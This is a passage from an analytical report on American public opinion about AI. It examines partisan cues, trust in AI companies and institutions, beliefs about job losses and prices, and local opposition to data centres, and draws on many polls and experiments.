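|---|---|---|---|
| Trump takes office and reverses Biden's oversight of AI | January 2025 | By March, Democrats distrust US regulation of AI more than Republicans do, the reverse of August 2024 | Good |
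| Action plan and "woke AI" order | July 2025 | Republican trust in AI brands stays flat, and Democratic trust rises until October | Poor |
| Action against state AI laws | December 2025 | Republican trust is still flat, and Democratic trust is already falling | Unclear |
| Trump rejects a slowdown and calls AI's dangers a "hoax" | September 2026 | Between May and October, the share who say AI is moving too fast falls 9 points among Republicans and rises 5 among Democrats | Good |

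The idea that supporters follow their party leaders' positions on AI best fits the pattern of trust in the government, but people do not need to know those positions to trust a government more when their own party runs it. The idea fits trust in AI companies less well. Democrats had seen Trump embrace the industry since January 2025, but their trust in AI brands kept rising for nine months before it fell in the autumn. They may have needed time to hear the message, or their own leaders may have begun to campaign against the industry only later. Layoffs and fear for jobs could also explain the fall, and they fit its timing at least as well.

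Republicans also did not follow the cue on regulation. University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published three weeks after the action plan, found that majorities of both parties supported all five regulatory proposals it tested. Respondents had read the argument that regulation might harm innovation and found it reasonable, but still wanted the rules. Nearly a year later, 58% of Republicans told Annenberg that the government had done too little.

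The strongest evidence that party leaders move their supporters' views on AI comes from September 2026. *Trump bashes AI regulations as rift in Congress widens* (Boudreaux, 2026) reports that Trump attacked the idea of AI guardrails in a speech on 14 September. The YouGov poll that found a 24-point party gap over "very serious" risks opened four days later, but no pollster had asked the same question just before the speech.

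### Anthropic as a contrast case

Trump courted most of the AI industry but attacked Anthropic. In February 2026, after the company refused to lift its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused it of endangering national security and ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products immediately, The Washington Times reports. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and within hours OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon.

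Anthropic sued in March, and on 27 August a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism. Huamani (2026), in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, quotes Lin's finding that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic". A month later, in a narrower case, an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on the company, with one judge dissenting, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

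According to the cue account, a company the president praises should gain trust among Republicans and lose it among Democrats, and a company he attacks should do the reverse. The Harris ranking can't show the effect of an attack, because its interviews ended too early. The party gap was smaller for Anthropic (1 point) than for OpenAI (12 points), but an attack should have produced a gap in the Democrats' favour.

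The ranking has other weaknesses as evidence. Harris first included Anthropic in 2026, so there is no earlier gap to compare. Under the assumptions used earlier for Harris's party samples, the margin of error on a single company's gap is at least 5 points, so Anthropic's true gap could be as large as 6. Anthropic also differs from OpenAI in more than its treatment by Trump. It sells mostly to businesses, it centres its public image on safety, and its founders have never sat beside the president at a White House dinner. Any of these differences could produce a narrow gap, and their effects can't be separated with only one such company.

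Other polls from that spring give conflicting evidence about how the public reacted. YouGov's March question about whether AI companies should be able to restrict military use divided the parties sharply, as the cue account predicts. A few weeks later, Slingshot Strategies told people about the refusal and the blacklisting, then asked what they thought of AI in war. Slingshot reports that people across party lines praised Anthropic, and that some saw the blacklisting as a point in its favour. But it gives no party percentages, and it described the refusal in terms that few people would object to. Most of its respondents also knew too little about the AI companies to tell them apart, which in Zaller's terms means they had never received the message.

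A better test would follow several companies for longer. If party leaders' cues matter, Anthropic's scores should rise among Democrats relative to Republicans between the 2026 and 2027 rankings, while the scores of companies on good terms with Trump should not. Even that result would be hard to interpret, because Anthropic's call for a slowdown in September gave Democrats a second reason to like it.

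### Experiments with political signals about AI

DiGiuseppe and Robison tested whether a political signal changes how people respond to a chatbot. Over the winter of 2025–26 they recruited 2,144 Americans online, each of whom held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person discussed that belief with ChatGPT, which they had instructed to argue for the economists' view without making things up. Before the conversation, a randomly chosen quarter of the sample read nothing, and another quarter read a general caution that AI can be biased. The remaining two groups read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party. One of these groups also read about Altman's political ties and saw a photograph of him with a politician from the other party, either Trump or Nancy Pelosi, a former Democratic Speaker of the House.

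| What people read first | Average fall in agreement with the mistaken belief (0–4 scale) | Loss of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 | |
| ChatGPT's data favours the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, with Altman's ties to the other party | 0.86 | 28% |

The general caution made almost no difference, so the effect came from mentioning the other party. Without a warning, 34% of people completely abandoned their mistaken belief, compared with 22% of those who read the strongest warning. People who read that warning also wrote more and argued more, which suggests they were defending their side. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans, though DiGiuseppe and Robison measured it less precisely within each party.

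Altman's political connections added little to the warning's effect. The difference between the two partisan warnings is 0.07 points, with a margin of error of about 0.17, so the photograph and the donations may have had no effect of their own. This is the nearest thing to a direct test of whether an executive's closeness to a politician matters, and it gives weak support at best. The strongest warning also lowered people's general trust in chatbots, but by only a tenth of a standard deviation, roughly enough to move an average person from the 50th to the 46th percentile. The experiment involved a single short conversation, and the warning came from researchers. Hearing such warnings for years from one's own senator might have a larger effect, or people might get used to them.

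No published experiment appears to have randomly varied which party respondents are told supports an AI policy. This would be the obvious way to test whether supporters take cues on AI from party leaders, and it would be simple to run. A pollster could describe a bill that blocks state AI laws to all respondents, then tell one third that Trump supports it, another third that Democratic leaders do, and the rest nothing about who supports it.

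The progressive campaign group Demand Progress (2025) asked voters about an AI bill backed by Trump and some Republicans. When the question didn't name the backers, Democrats opposed the bill by 57% to 30%. The group then told Democrats who was behind the bill and asked whether Democratic leaders should support it; 70% said leaders should oppose it and 15% said they should support it. The change looks like a reaction against Trump, but everyone heard the questions in the same order, and the second one asked what leaders should do. A Democrat who likes the bill might still want the party to fight the president over it. Republicans were asked only the question without names, and they opposed the bill by 47% to 41%, even though it was Trump's policy.

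*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) randomly assigned people to read about either Democratic or Republican candidates who used AI to deceive voters. Because the experiment varied the party of the candidates misusing AI, it tests whether partisans excuse their own side's conduct but cannot show whether they adopt its policies.

For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that wants AI companies held liable for harm, showed voters statements by public figures in random order without naming the speakers. Voters agreed more strongly with Pope Leo XIV and with Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, than with the AI investor Marc Andreessen, according to the institute's *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*. The institute picked the quotations, and no group saw them with the names attached,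 so the survey does not measure how names affect agreement. It does suggest that Trump's own voters are initially inclined against his support for the industry.

### Parties that disagree with themselves

Republican voters hear more than one message about AI. Trump and advisers such as David Sacks want few restrictions, and some Republicans in Congress follow them. Hawley does not, and his campaign against the industry has exposed a rift in the party, according to a Politico report relayed by Raw Story (*MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession*, 2026). After Trump called AI's dangers a hoax, more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the broadcaster MS NOW that they took the risks seriously (Raw Story, *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk*, 2026). Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, called for more oversight in the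 same week as the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders (Hale, *Senator Bernie Sanders and Trump ally Steve Bannon unite*, 2026).

Republican leaders have disagreed over whether states should regulate AI. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, and 17 Republican governors publicly opposed them, according to Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. Politico's *Poll* (2026) reports that Florida governor Ron DeSantis tried and failed to pass an AI "bill of rights", and that the administration told Republicans in Utah it categorically opposed their AI safety bill. In the same article, Dean Ball, the lead author of Trump's action plan, says Republican voters by and large do not believe that having no regulation is best. In Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, a critic accuses the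 president's main AI adviser of representing Big Tech against the interests of the base.

Democrats criticise Trump's approach but disagree about whether to pause the building of data centres. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want a pause. Kristen Gonzalez, a state senator in New York, doubted that Anthropic's promise to pay for its data centres' needs was a clear win for consumers, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Moderate Democrats would rather set conditions on construction than stop it. Some Republicans also support a pause, including Tom Leonard, who called for a one-year moratorium in his campaign for governor of Michigan.

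Party cues should move people less when a party's leaders disagree. A 2020 study by Agadjanian, cited by Barber and Pope, found that conflicting information from within a party weakens the effect of its cues. Zaller's model gives the same result. If Carol also hears Hawley and accepts three of his criticisms, four of her eleven ideas are favourable, and her chance of a favourable answer drops from 50% to 36%. The gap between her and her Democratic neighbour shrinks from 36 points to 22.

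Party gaps should therefore be narrow where a party's leaders disagree with one another and wide where they agree. As expected, Republicans and Democrats are almost equally unwilling to let companies set their own safety standards, a question that divides Republican politicians, and they are far apart on whether to trust Trump's government. The pattern holds less well for the pace of AI development, where the gap grew to 23 points while Republican lawmakers were openly contradicting the president. Voters probably heard him more often than they heard the dissenters. Even so, 59% of Republicans said in October that AI was advancing too quickly, so most had not followed him.

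Much of this influence may come from Trump personally. Morning Consult found that trust in AI brands differs more between people who approve and disapprove of him than between the parties, and in Barber and Pope's original experiment his admirers were among the easiest to sway. A Republican successor who shared Hawley's views could remove much of the party gap on AI companies even if Democrats' views stayed the same.

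## Jobs, prices and data centres as sources of opposition

Most Republican voters still want more regulation of AI than Trump does, perhaps because many of them expect to lose from it. People judge an economic change partly by who they think will gain and who will lose. In research on foreign trade, people who think open markets make goods cheaper are less supportive of trade barriers, whatever their own economic position. If AI works the same way, a voter who thinks it will enrich companies and cost workers their jobs has a reason, independent of party leaders, to distrust those companies, and may also look for parties and policies that promise protection.

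### Four beliefs about who gains

*Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 6,056 people, half American and half Canadian, about the economic effects of AI. YouGov recruited them from its opt-in panel in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared. Respondents watched a short video about ChatGPT, read about a company that used this kind of software, and predicted how the software would affect the company's profits, demand for its products, and their quality and price. They also predicted the effect on workers' skills, wages, hiring and inequality. Most expected profits to rise. They thought products would get better but no cheaper, and few expected more hiring or higher pay.

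To find which predictions went together, the researchers used latent class analysis, a statistical method that looks for hidden groups in people's answers. Suppose 50 people in 100 say AI will cut wages and 50 say it will cut hiring. If the two answers were unrelated, about 25 people would give both, but 34 do. Two hidden groups of 50 would produce that number if pessimists had an 80% chance of giving each answer and optimists had a 20% chance. Then 32 pessimists (50 × 0.8 × 0.8) and 2 optimists (50 × 0.2 × 0.2) would give both answers, so a person who gives both has a 94% chance (32 in 34) of being a pessimist.

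The software does this for all eight questions at once. The researchers choose how many groups to look for but don't define them beforehand. Borwein and colleagues chose four because each additional group improved the fit less than the one before.

| Group | Share | What its members tend to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Substituters | 37.5% | Companies profit, while AI replaces workers, cuts wages and hiring, and makes products worse and dearer |
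| Complementers | 33.5% | AI makes workers more skilled and products better, and raises demand and profits, though prices rise and hiring falls |
| Uncertains | 17% | They do not know |
| Skeptics | 12% | AI makes little difference to anything |

American Substituters and Skeptics were both more likely than Complementers to have voted for Trump in 2020 and less likely to have voted for Biden. In Canada, Substituters were less likely than Complementers to have voted for the centrist Liberals in 2021 and more likely to have voted for the New Democrats, a left-wing party with close ties to unions. Since Substituters leaned further right than Complementers in the US but further left in Canada, their belief probably isn't inherently tied to either side. It also cannot have caused those votes, because people cast them before ChatGPT existed. Education and place may have shaped both the belief and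 the votes, since Complementers were more often urban and university-educated.

Respondents could also pick up to three policies from a list of ten. Regulating AI and retraining workers were the most popular choices across the groups. Substituters were more likely than Complementers to want taxes on AI, regulation of it and less immigration, especially of low-skilled workers. Complementers more often chose education and retraining. Borwein and colleagues describe this as a contrast between delaying job losses and helping workers adapt, but Complementers were also more likely to want limits on trade, which doesn't fit that contrast.

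Politicians may underestimate how common it is to believe that AI replaces workers. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents. The constituents were more likely to see AI as a replacement for workers and to want short-term protection.

### Jobs weighed against prices

*Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, by Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, reports an experiment on how people weigh jobs against prices. The experiment comes from the same 2023 survey as the first study, so it does not confirm that study independently. It used a conjoint design, in which people judge descriptions whose details the researchers vary at random. There were 81 scenarios, about either AI or offshoring (moving work to other countries, usually cheaper ones), and each respondent judged four on the same subject.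 Vandenbroeck's repost of *The Coming AI Backlash*, the team's article for *Foreign Affairs*, gives examples. In one scenario, AI halved the price of smartphones, eliminated a quarter of factory jobs and created 25% more jobs in data science. In another, prices stayed the same and a quarter of customer-service jobs disappeared.

Because the scenarios combine details at random, the researchers can isolate the effect of each detail. If, for example, scenarios with a price cut average 3.4 out of 5 and those without one average 3.0, the price cut raises the score by 0.4 points. If scenarios with job losses average 3.0 and those without average 3.3, job losses lower the score by 0.3 points. A typical respondent would then accept the job losses to get the lower price.

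In the real experiment, people responded at least as strongly to price changes as to job changes in every scenario. That result depends on the sizes the team chose, since halving the price of a phone is a large gain for anyone, while most people would not be directly affected by the loss of a quarter of factory jobs. The result is still awkward for AI companies, because the same respondents did not expect AI to make products cheaper, which is the benefit that might have made up for lost jobs.

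In late 2023, people preferred AI to offshoring. Democrats did so most clearly, while Republicans' support was more mixed. Pew was also finding at the time that Democrats were less worried about AI than Republicans, and the difference may have shrunk or reversed since.

Respondents also rated possible policies from 1 (strong opposition) to 5 (strong support). Retraining averaged about 4, immigration restrictions 3.4 and trade restrictions 3.2. According to the *Foreign Affairs* article, Republicans gave immigration restrictions 4.0, more than they gave retraining, and trade restrictions 3.5, about the same as retraining. These figures contradict the claim, made in both that article and Northeastern University's *Americans and Canadians agree*, that retraining came first regardless of party.

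Party seems to affect which remedy people favour, even when they share a fear. *Misattributed Blame*, by the political scientist Nicole Wu, examines how people blame immigrants and foreign workers for losses that technology causes. According to Vandenbroeck's repost, Wu found that Republicans who were told that robots threaten jobs became much more hostile to immigrants, while Democrats turned against trade. When the polling firm Change Research asked voters for their own ideas, calls for a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) came mostly from Democrats and younger people (Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce*).

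### Speeches about winners and losers

Borwein and colleagues think politicians could easily exploit these beliefs, but a larger experiment suggests it would be harder. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 adults in Germany, Italy and the United States in October and early November 2024 for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. They preregistered the study, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

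Each person was assigned at random to read nothing or one of three speeches by an invented politician. The optimistic speech predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote AI and automation. The pessimistic speech predicted worse working conditions and fewer jobs, and promised to protect workers. The balanced speech called the future uncertain and promised both kinds of policy. Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation, gave their reasons, and chose whether to sign one of three Change.org petitions that matched the speeches. The table shows the effects of the speeches in percentage points.

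| | No speech | Optimistic speech | Balanced speech | Pessimistic speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians should intervene | 64% | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses as a reason | | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign a petition | 45% | −3.0 | −3.5 | no clear effect |

The speeches had the most effect on people who had started out with the opposite view. The optimistic speech reduced demand for intervention only among pessimists, and the other two raised concern about jobs mostly among optimists. None of the three made people more willing to sign a petition.

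Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces both mobilisation and polarisation. Their claim about polarisation is close to Fiorina's use of the word, because the optimistic and balanced speeches made people who would still sign a petition more likely to choose the middle one. Their claim about mobilisation is too broad, because the pessimistic speech, which someone campaigning against AI would give, did not make people less willing to sign.

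The effects were similar across the three countries and across the political spectrum, but two months later they had disappeared among the 2,991 people who answered a follow-up survey. Participants read an invented politician's speech only once, which is much less exposure than a campaign would give.

Fear of job losses may also discourage people from taking part in politics. *Perceiving AI as labor replacing reduces democratic legitimacy* (2026) describes two experiments, one in Britain and one in the United States, each with about 1,200 people. Participants who read that AI replaces workers lost more trust in democracy than those who read that it creates jobs, and they were less willing to engage in politics concerning AI's future.

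### Fears for jobs, by party

Americans have become more pessimistic about jobs since those experiments. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll of 1,397 adults, found that 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% eleven months earlier. Young adults were the most pessimistic. The Gallup–Bentley survey found that 79% expected fewer jobs, and Pew's found 71%.

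The share in Quinnipiac's poll was 78% among Democrats, 73% among independents and 61% among Republicans. The party gap was smaller in the Harris Poll, where 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected personal harm. In late 2023, by contrast, the Substituters, who thought AI would replace workers, leaned Republican. The questions differ, and the Substituters shared a set of beliefs, not just that one, but the parties have probably swapped places, as they did on worry about AI in general.

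If so, beliefs about who loses from AI depend partly on party, and the two explanations for the party gap overlap. Borwein and colleagues had warned that the Trump administration's alliance with AI firms might change which party's voters held which belief, at least for a time, but they expected a large share of Republican voters to keep seeing AI as a threat to workers. Most Republicans (61%) still expect AI to lead to job losses. Magistro (2026), in *Mapping the Mindsets*, announced a two-year project to track these beliefs.

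Voters also hold politicians responsible for such losses. The political scientist Leonardo Baccini and colleagues gave 3,500 Americans short accounts of 1,000 layoffs and varied the cause. According to McGill University, people expected a political response when the cause was automation or offshoring, but not when it was bankruptcy.

That makes job losses a promising theme for the party out of power. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, asked people to choose between federal help for workers who lose their jobs to AI and incentives for technology companies, even if those companies were "to profit while eliminating jobs in the US". Nearly 60% chose the workers, and the share was 67% among people who had voted for Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024 (Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine*). The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation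 (ITIF), a think tank that generally takes the industry's side, objected in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) that the poll was a Democratic messaging document whose last slide identified which arguments about AI most increased support for Democrats. Criticism of the wording is fair, and given how harshly the question described the alternative, it is surprising that about 40% of people did not choose the workers.

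### The workers most exposed to AI

If expected losses cause hostility, the workers whose jobs AI could most easily do should be the most hostile, whatever their party. Chatbots write, summarise and analyse, so they threaten office work more than manual work. Quinnipiac's poll allows a rough check. The figures are percentages, and Quinnipiac asked only the 800 employed respondents about their own jobs.

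| Group | AI will reduce job opportunities | Concerned AI may make own job obsolete | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | AI's leaders do not represent my interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 61 | 26 | 52 | 35 |
| Democrats | 78 | 24 | 59 | 54 |
| Independents | 73 | 34 | 58 | 54 |
| White-collar workers | 71 | 32 | 50 | not published |
| Blue-collar workers | 73 | 22 | 59 | not published |
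| Household income under $50,000 | 72 | 30 | 60 | 45 |
| Household income over $200,000 | 63 | 21 | 41 | 48 |

White-collar workers were 10 points more concerned about their own jobs than blue-collar workers were, but 9 points less likely to expect AI to do them more harm than good. If each group made up half of the employed sample, the margin of error on these gaps would be about 9 points, so both are uncertain. Even so, they give no sign that exposure to AI makes workers more hostile to it. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of Western Europe, offers an explanation: highly exposed workers tend to expect AI to make them more productive and so improve their pay and prospects.

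The party gap does not come from fear for one's own job either. Employed Democrats and Republicans were about equally concerned that AI would make their jobs obsolete, although they were 17 points apart on job opportunities in general. Americans of all kinds are more pessimistic about other people's work than about their own. In a survey of 1,500 workers for Economic Innovation Group's *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, 24% called AI a threat to their own career and 42% called it a threat to jobs more broadly. The speeches in Battiston and colleagues' experiment also had no significant effect on how likely people thought they were to lose their own job. Politicians and the news can influence opinions about the whole economy more easily than opinions about one's own job, because few people can check the former against experience.

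Income predicts people's views of AI better than occupation does. The richest households were 19 points less likely than the poorest to expect more harm than good from it, although the poll can have included only a small number of the richest. IntelligentHQ's *The Violent AI Backlash* (2026) reports that 56% of Americans earning under $50,000 fear AI will replace jobs their families depend on. In it, the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily says many Americans doubt they will be among the winners because of what technology has done over the past 20 years.

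Distrust of the people in charge, by contrast, varies more by party than by income. In the last column of the table, which is the closest Quinnipiac came to asking about trust in AI companies, the richest and poorest households were only 3 points apart, while Democrats and Republicans were 19 apart. Much of the party gap exists because more Republicans had no view, with 56% of them saying they did not know enough to answer, compared with 42% of Democrats. Only 5% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats said AI's leaders represented their interests.

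Experiments that tell people their jobs are at risk have had mixed results. *Technology Threats to Employment, Issues, and Candidate and Party Preferences*, published in 2022 before ChatGPT appeared, found that this information did not explain which issues people wanted candidates to put first, though it made Republicans slightly keener on their own party's candidates. A more recent study by Anelli and colleagues, which Battiston and colleagues cite, showed workers videos of a language model doing the main task of their own occupation. The videos affected their support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not for redistributing income. A concrete threat to one's own job may therefore matter more than the polls suggest.

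None of these studies reports a direct test, which would compare trust in AI companies between exposed and unexposed workers within each party. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026) describes a related registered experiment on whether people judge AI differently when they think of themselves as members of an economic group or of a cultural one. With 600 to 800 participants, it can reliably detect only large differences between the groups, of about half a standard deviation.

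### Data centres

The link between expected losses and opposition is clearer for data centres, because it is easy to see the losses and who bears them. Quinnipiac found that 65% of adults would oppose an AI data centre in their community and 24% would support one. A poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center also found more than 60% opposed, according to Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site.

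Quinnipiac read each side a list of three possible reasons. Among opponents, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise, so nearly half of all adults oppose a local data centre at least partly because of electricity costs. Among supporters, 77% cited new jobs. The two sides disagree about the facts as well as their priorities, since opponents complain that data centres bring few long-term jobs. The opponents' list did not include loss of land, dislike of AI or distrust of the company behind the project, so the poll does not measure how much these contribute to opposition.

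A higher electricity bill may be the first price change many households connect with AI. Time (2026) puts rising bills first among the effects that spread the debate over AI policy beyond specialists. This fits the conjoint result that people care about prices at least as much as jobs, and the success of the pay-their-share message Navigator tested.

Opposition to data centres does not follow party closely. Quinnipiac describes the majority against local data centres as "across the board". Most Republicans do not expect AI to harm the environment, so many Republican opponents must have another reason, most likely their bills. Politicians are also divided within their parties. Maine's legislature passed the first statewide ban, but Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it (vanden Heuvel, 2026). Dozens of local governments have adopted moratoria, and community opposition has blocked or delayed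 projects worth tens of billions of dollars, according to City Journal, a conservative magazine that regrets this.

It is harder to establish whether opposition depends on place. Most people answering a question about "your community" have to imagine living beside a data centre, because a national sample of 1,397 adults contains few who do. Noise and water use are local, but the cost of new power lines and power stations can raise bills across a whole region. A better study would compare towns where a company has proposed a data centre with similar towns where none has, and would measure trust in the company as well as attitudes to the site. Some companies, including Anthropic, have promised to cover the power costs of their data centres. If they keep that promise and bills stop rising, the remaining opposition will better indicate how many people object to AI itself.

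## Whether hostility to AI belongs to a wider distrust of technology and institutions

Part of the hostility to AI may come from older attitudes. Some people who oppose a data centre or distrust OpenAI may have distrusted technology firms long before chatbots existed, and others may distrust nearly every large organisation. There are three possible explanations, and each leads to different predictions.

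One explanation for hostility to AI is that people hold against it what they already disliked about the companies that sell it. If so, they should rate AI much as they rate social media, their opinion of the companies should have worsened before their opinion of AI did, and whichever party is angrier at technology companies should also be angrier at AI.

Hostility to AI may also be part of a general distrust of institutions. If so, people with little confidence in banks, courts and newspapers would also have little in AI companies, and the parties would swap views of AI companies when the presidency passes from one party to the other, as they do with other institutions.

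People may also be hostile to AI for reasons separate from any wider distrust, such as job losses or the fear of losing control of machines. Their opinions of AI would then differ from their opinions of older technologies and would not line up with the values that divide people on other subjects. More than one of these explanations can be true.

### Republicans, Democrats and technology companies since 2015

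In 2015 most people in both parties thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country. UPI (2019), reporting a Pew poll, put the share at 72% of Republicans and 71% of all adults. By 2019 the national figure had fallen to 50%. Pew Research Center's *Americans have become much less positive about tech companies’ impact on the U.S* (2019) reports 44% for Republicans and 54% for Democrats that year, a drop of 28 points for Republicans and about 20 for Democrats. UPI mentions scandals such as the one involving Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained the data of millions of Facebook users without their consent.

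Republicans also objected to content moderation, the decisions platforms make about which posts to remove. In a 2018 survey that Pew cites, 72% of Americans thought it likely that social media sites deliberately censored political views the sites found objectionable. Many conservatives believed their own views were being censored. In January 2021, Facebook and Twitter suspended Trump's accounts after his supporters attacked the Capitol. About 27% of Republicans trusted Silicon Valley that year, based on the 12-point rise to 39% that Morning Consult (2025) reports. In February 2024, most Republicans still thought the major technology companies were biased towards liberals, according to the Benton Institute's *Americans’ Views of Technology Companies* (2024).

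At first Republicans were angry at technology companies but not at business in general. Between 2016 and 2019 the share of Republicans who thought large corporations had a positive effect rose from 34% to 45%, while the share of Democrats fell from 26% to 17%. Technology companies were the one kind of big business that Democrats liked better than Republicans did, which The Harris Poll attributes to people seeing the companies as sympathetic to progressive values. By August 2021 Republican disapproval had spread beyond technology companies, as the title of Pew Research Center's *Republicans grow more critical of big corporations, banks, other institutions* (2021) indicates.

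Republicans then overtook Democrats in their confidence in technology companies. Every June, Gallup asks Americans how much confidence they have in a list of institutions, which has included "large technology companies" since 2020. In Gallup (2024), 32% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in them. In Gallup (2026), 13% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans did. The change from a 12-point Democratic lead to a 16-point Republican one is a 28-point swing. Gallup interviewed 298 Republicans and 256 Democrats in 2024, and if the 2026 samples were similar, the swing is more than twice its margin of error, which is about 13 points after allowing for weighting.

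At least half of the Democratic loss came in the first year. Gallup's *Democrats' Confidence in U.S. Institutions Sinks to New Low* (2025) reports a double-digit fall in Democrats' confidence in technology companies between June 2024 and June 2025, a period that covers Trump's election, his inauguration and the executives' visits to Washington. Morning Consult also connects the shift to the industry's efforts to win Trump's favor. Its own polling showed a slower change. In September 2025, 43% of Democrats still trusted Silicon Valley, 4 points more than Republicans, though a gap that small could be due to chance. People also more readily report "some or a lot" of trust in a place than strong confidence in companies.

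### Technology companies among other institutions

Gallup's list lets readers check whether technology companies are unusual. The table gives the percentage of each party, excluding leaners, with "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence in seven of the 17 institutions that Gallup covered in both years. The last column shows how far the party gap moved in the Republicans' favour.

| Institution | Republicans 2024 | Democrats 2024 | Republicans 2026 | Democrats 2026 | Movement |
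|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 61 | 44 | 75 | 30 | 28 |
| Large technology companies | 20 | 32 | 29 | 13 | 28 |
| Criminal justice system | 11 | 29 | 22 | 13 | 27 |
| Big business | 19 | 15 | 32 | 8 | 20 |
| Banks | 25 | 36 | 38 | 30 | 19 |
| Medical system | 30 | 40 | 30 | 26 | 14 |
| Public schools | 15 | 36 | 16 | 35 | 2 |

The party gap in confidence moved towards the Republicans on all 17 institutions, including ones that have nothing to do with technology. Gallup concluded in 2025 that confidence may depend less on how well an institution performs than on who has power over it. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* reports that Republicans are now 13 points more confident in institutions on average than Democrats, a record. Democrats' distrust of Google in 2026 may simply be part of a wider distrust of institutions while Trump is president.

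That cannot be the whole explanation, because technology companies moved about twice as far as the median institution, which moved 15 points. Democrats' confidence in technology companies fell by 19 points, more than in any other institution except the presidency and the military, while their confidence in banks fell by 6. The extra movement is only about as large as the margin of error, so the party figures alone do not prove that something else is involved.

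The national figures are better evidence that distrust of technology companies is not just part of a wider distrust of institutions. Confidence in 14 core institutions has barely changed since 2024, going from 28% to 27%, but confidence in technology companies fell from 27% to 20%. The share of Americans with very little or no confidence in technology companies rose from 32% to 41% in the year to June 2026, and Gallup found no comparable rise for any other institution. Between 2024 and 2026, that share rose from 24% to 53% among Democrats and fell from 34% to 24% among Republicans. General distrust of institutions explains why Democrats replaced Republicans as the party with less confidence in technology companies, but it does not explain why confidence in them fell nationally.

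In 2019, 35% of voters saw technology companies as the greater threat to the country's future and 58% saw government that way. In June 2026 the figures were 52% and 47%, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026). Trump was president both times, so a change of administration cannot account for the difference. Republicans were evenly split on the question in 2026, so fear of technology companies is not confined to Democrats. Fox gives no figures for the years between 2019 and 2026, and much of the change may have come before ChatGPT.

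### AI compared with older technologies

Most Americans who are hostile to AI are not hostile to technology in general. The percentages below come from YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), a survey of 2,177 adult citizens, conducted between 18 February and 1 March 2026, on how various technologies had affected their own lives.

| Technology | Positive | Negative | Neither or not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
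| Computers | 72 | 5 | 24 |
| The internet | 72 | 8 | 20 |
| Smartphones | 65 | 13 | 21 |
| Television | 55 | 9 | 36 |
| Social media | 35 | 30 | 35 |
| AI | 30 | 26 | 44 |

AI and social media score far below everything else and almost the same as each other. This is what we would expect if AI inherited the companies' bad reputation, since social media did the most to ruin it. But the similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two scores could have different causes. People have had some twenty years to become disappointed with social media, while 44% have no clear view of how AI has affected their lives.

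People also rate technology more favorably when asked about its effect on their own lives than on society. In an earlier Pew Research Center survey, 74% of Americans said the major technology companies' products had done them more good than harm, and 63% said the same of society. People likewise expect AI to do more good for them than for the country.

Fear of the technology and fear of its makers can also move in opposite directions. In 2023 and 2026, Fox asked voters to describe their feelings about AI in their own words. The share who called it frightening or dangerous fell from 16% to 10%, and the share who called it innovative or helpful doubled from 7% to 14%. The share who expressed caution or distrust rose from 8% to 12%. Over a longer period, voters had become much more likely to name technology companies as the greater threat. But 79% said they control technology rather than being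 controlled by it, the same share as nearly thirty years ago.

### Whether people's values sort them into AI camps

If hostility to AI were part of a wider outlook, people who share that outlook should mostly agree about AI. Flanders and Nungsari tested this in *Conditional Values* (2026) using the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire on religion, family, politics, science and trust. Its newest wave asks whether AI is good or bad for humanity. They used provisional data from 40,960 people in 24 countries, including the United States, where interviews began in 2024 or 2025. About 12% of respondents had not heard of AI. Of those who called it good or bad, 57.4% said good.

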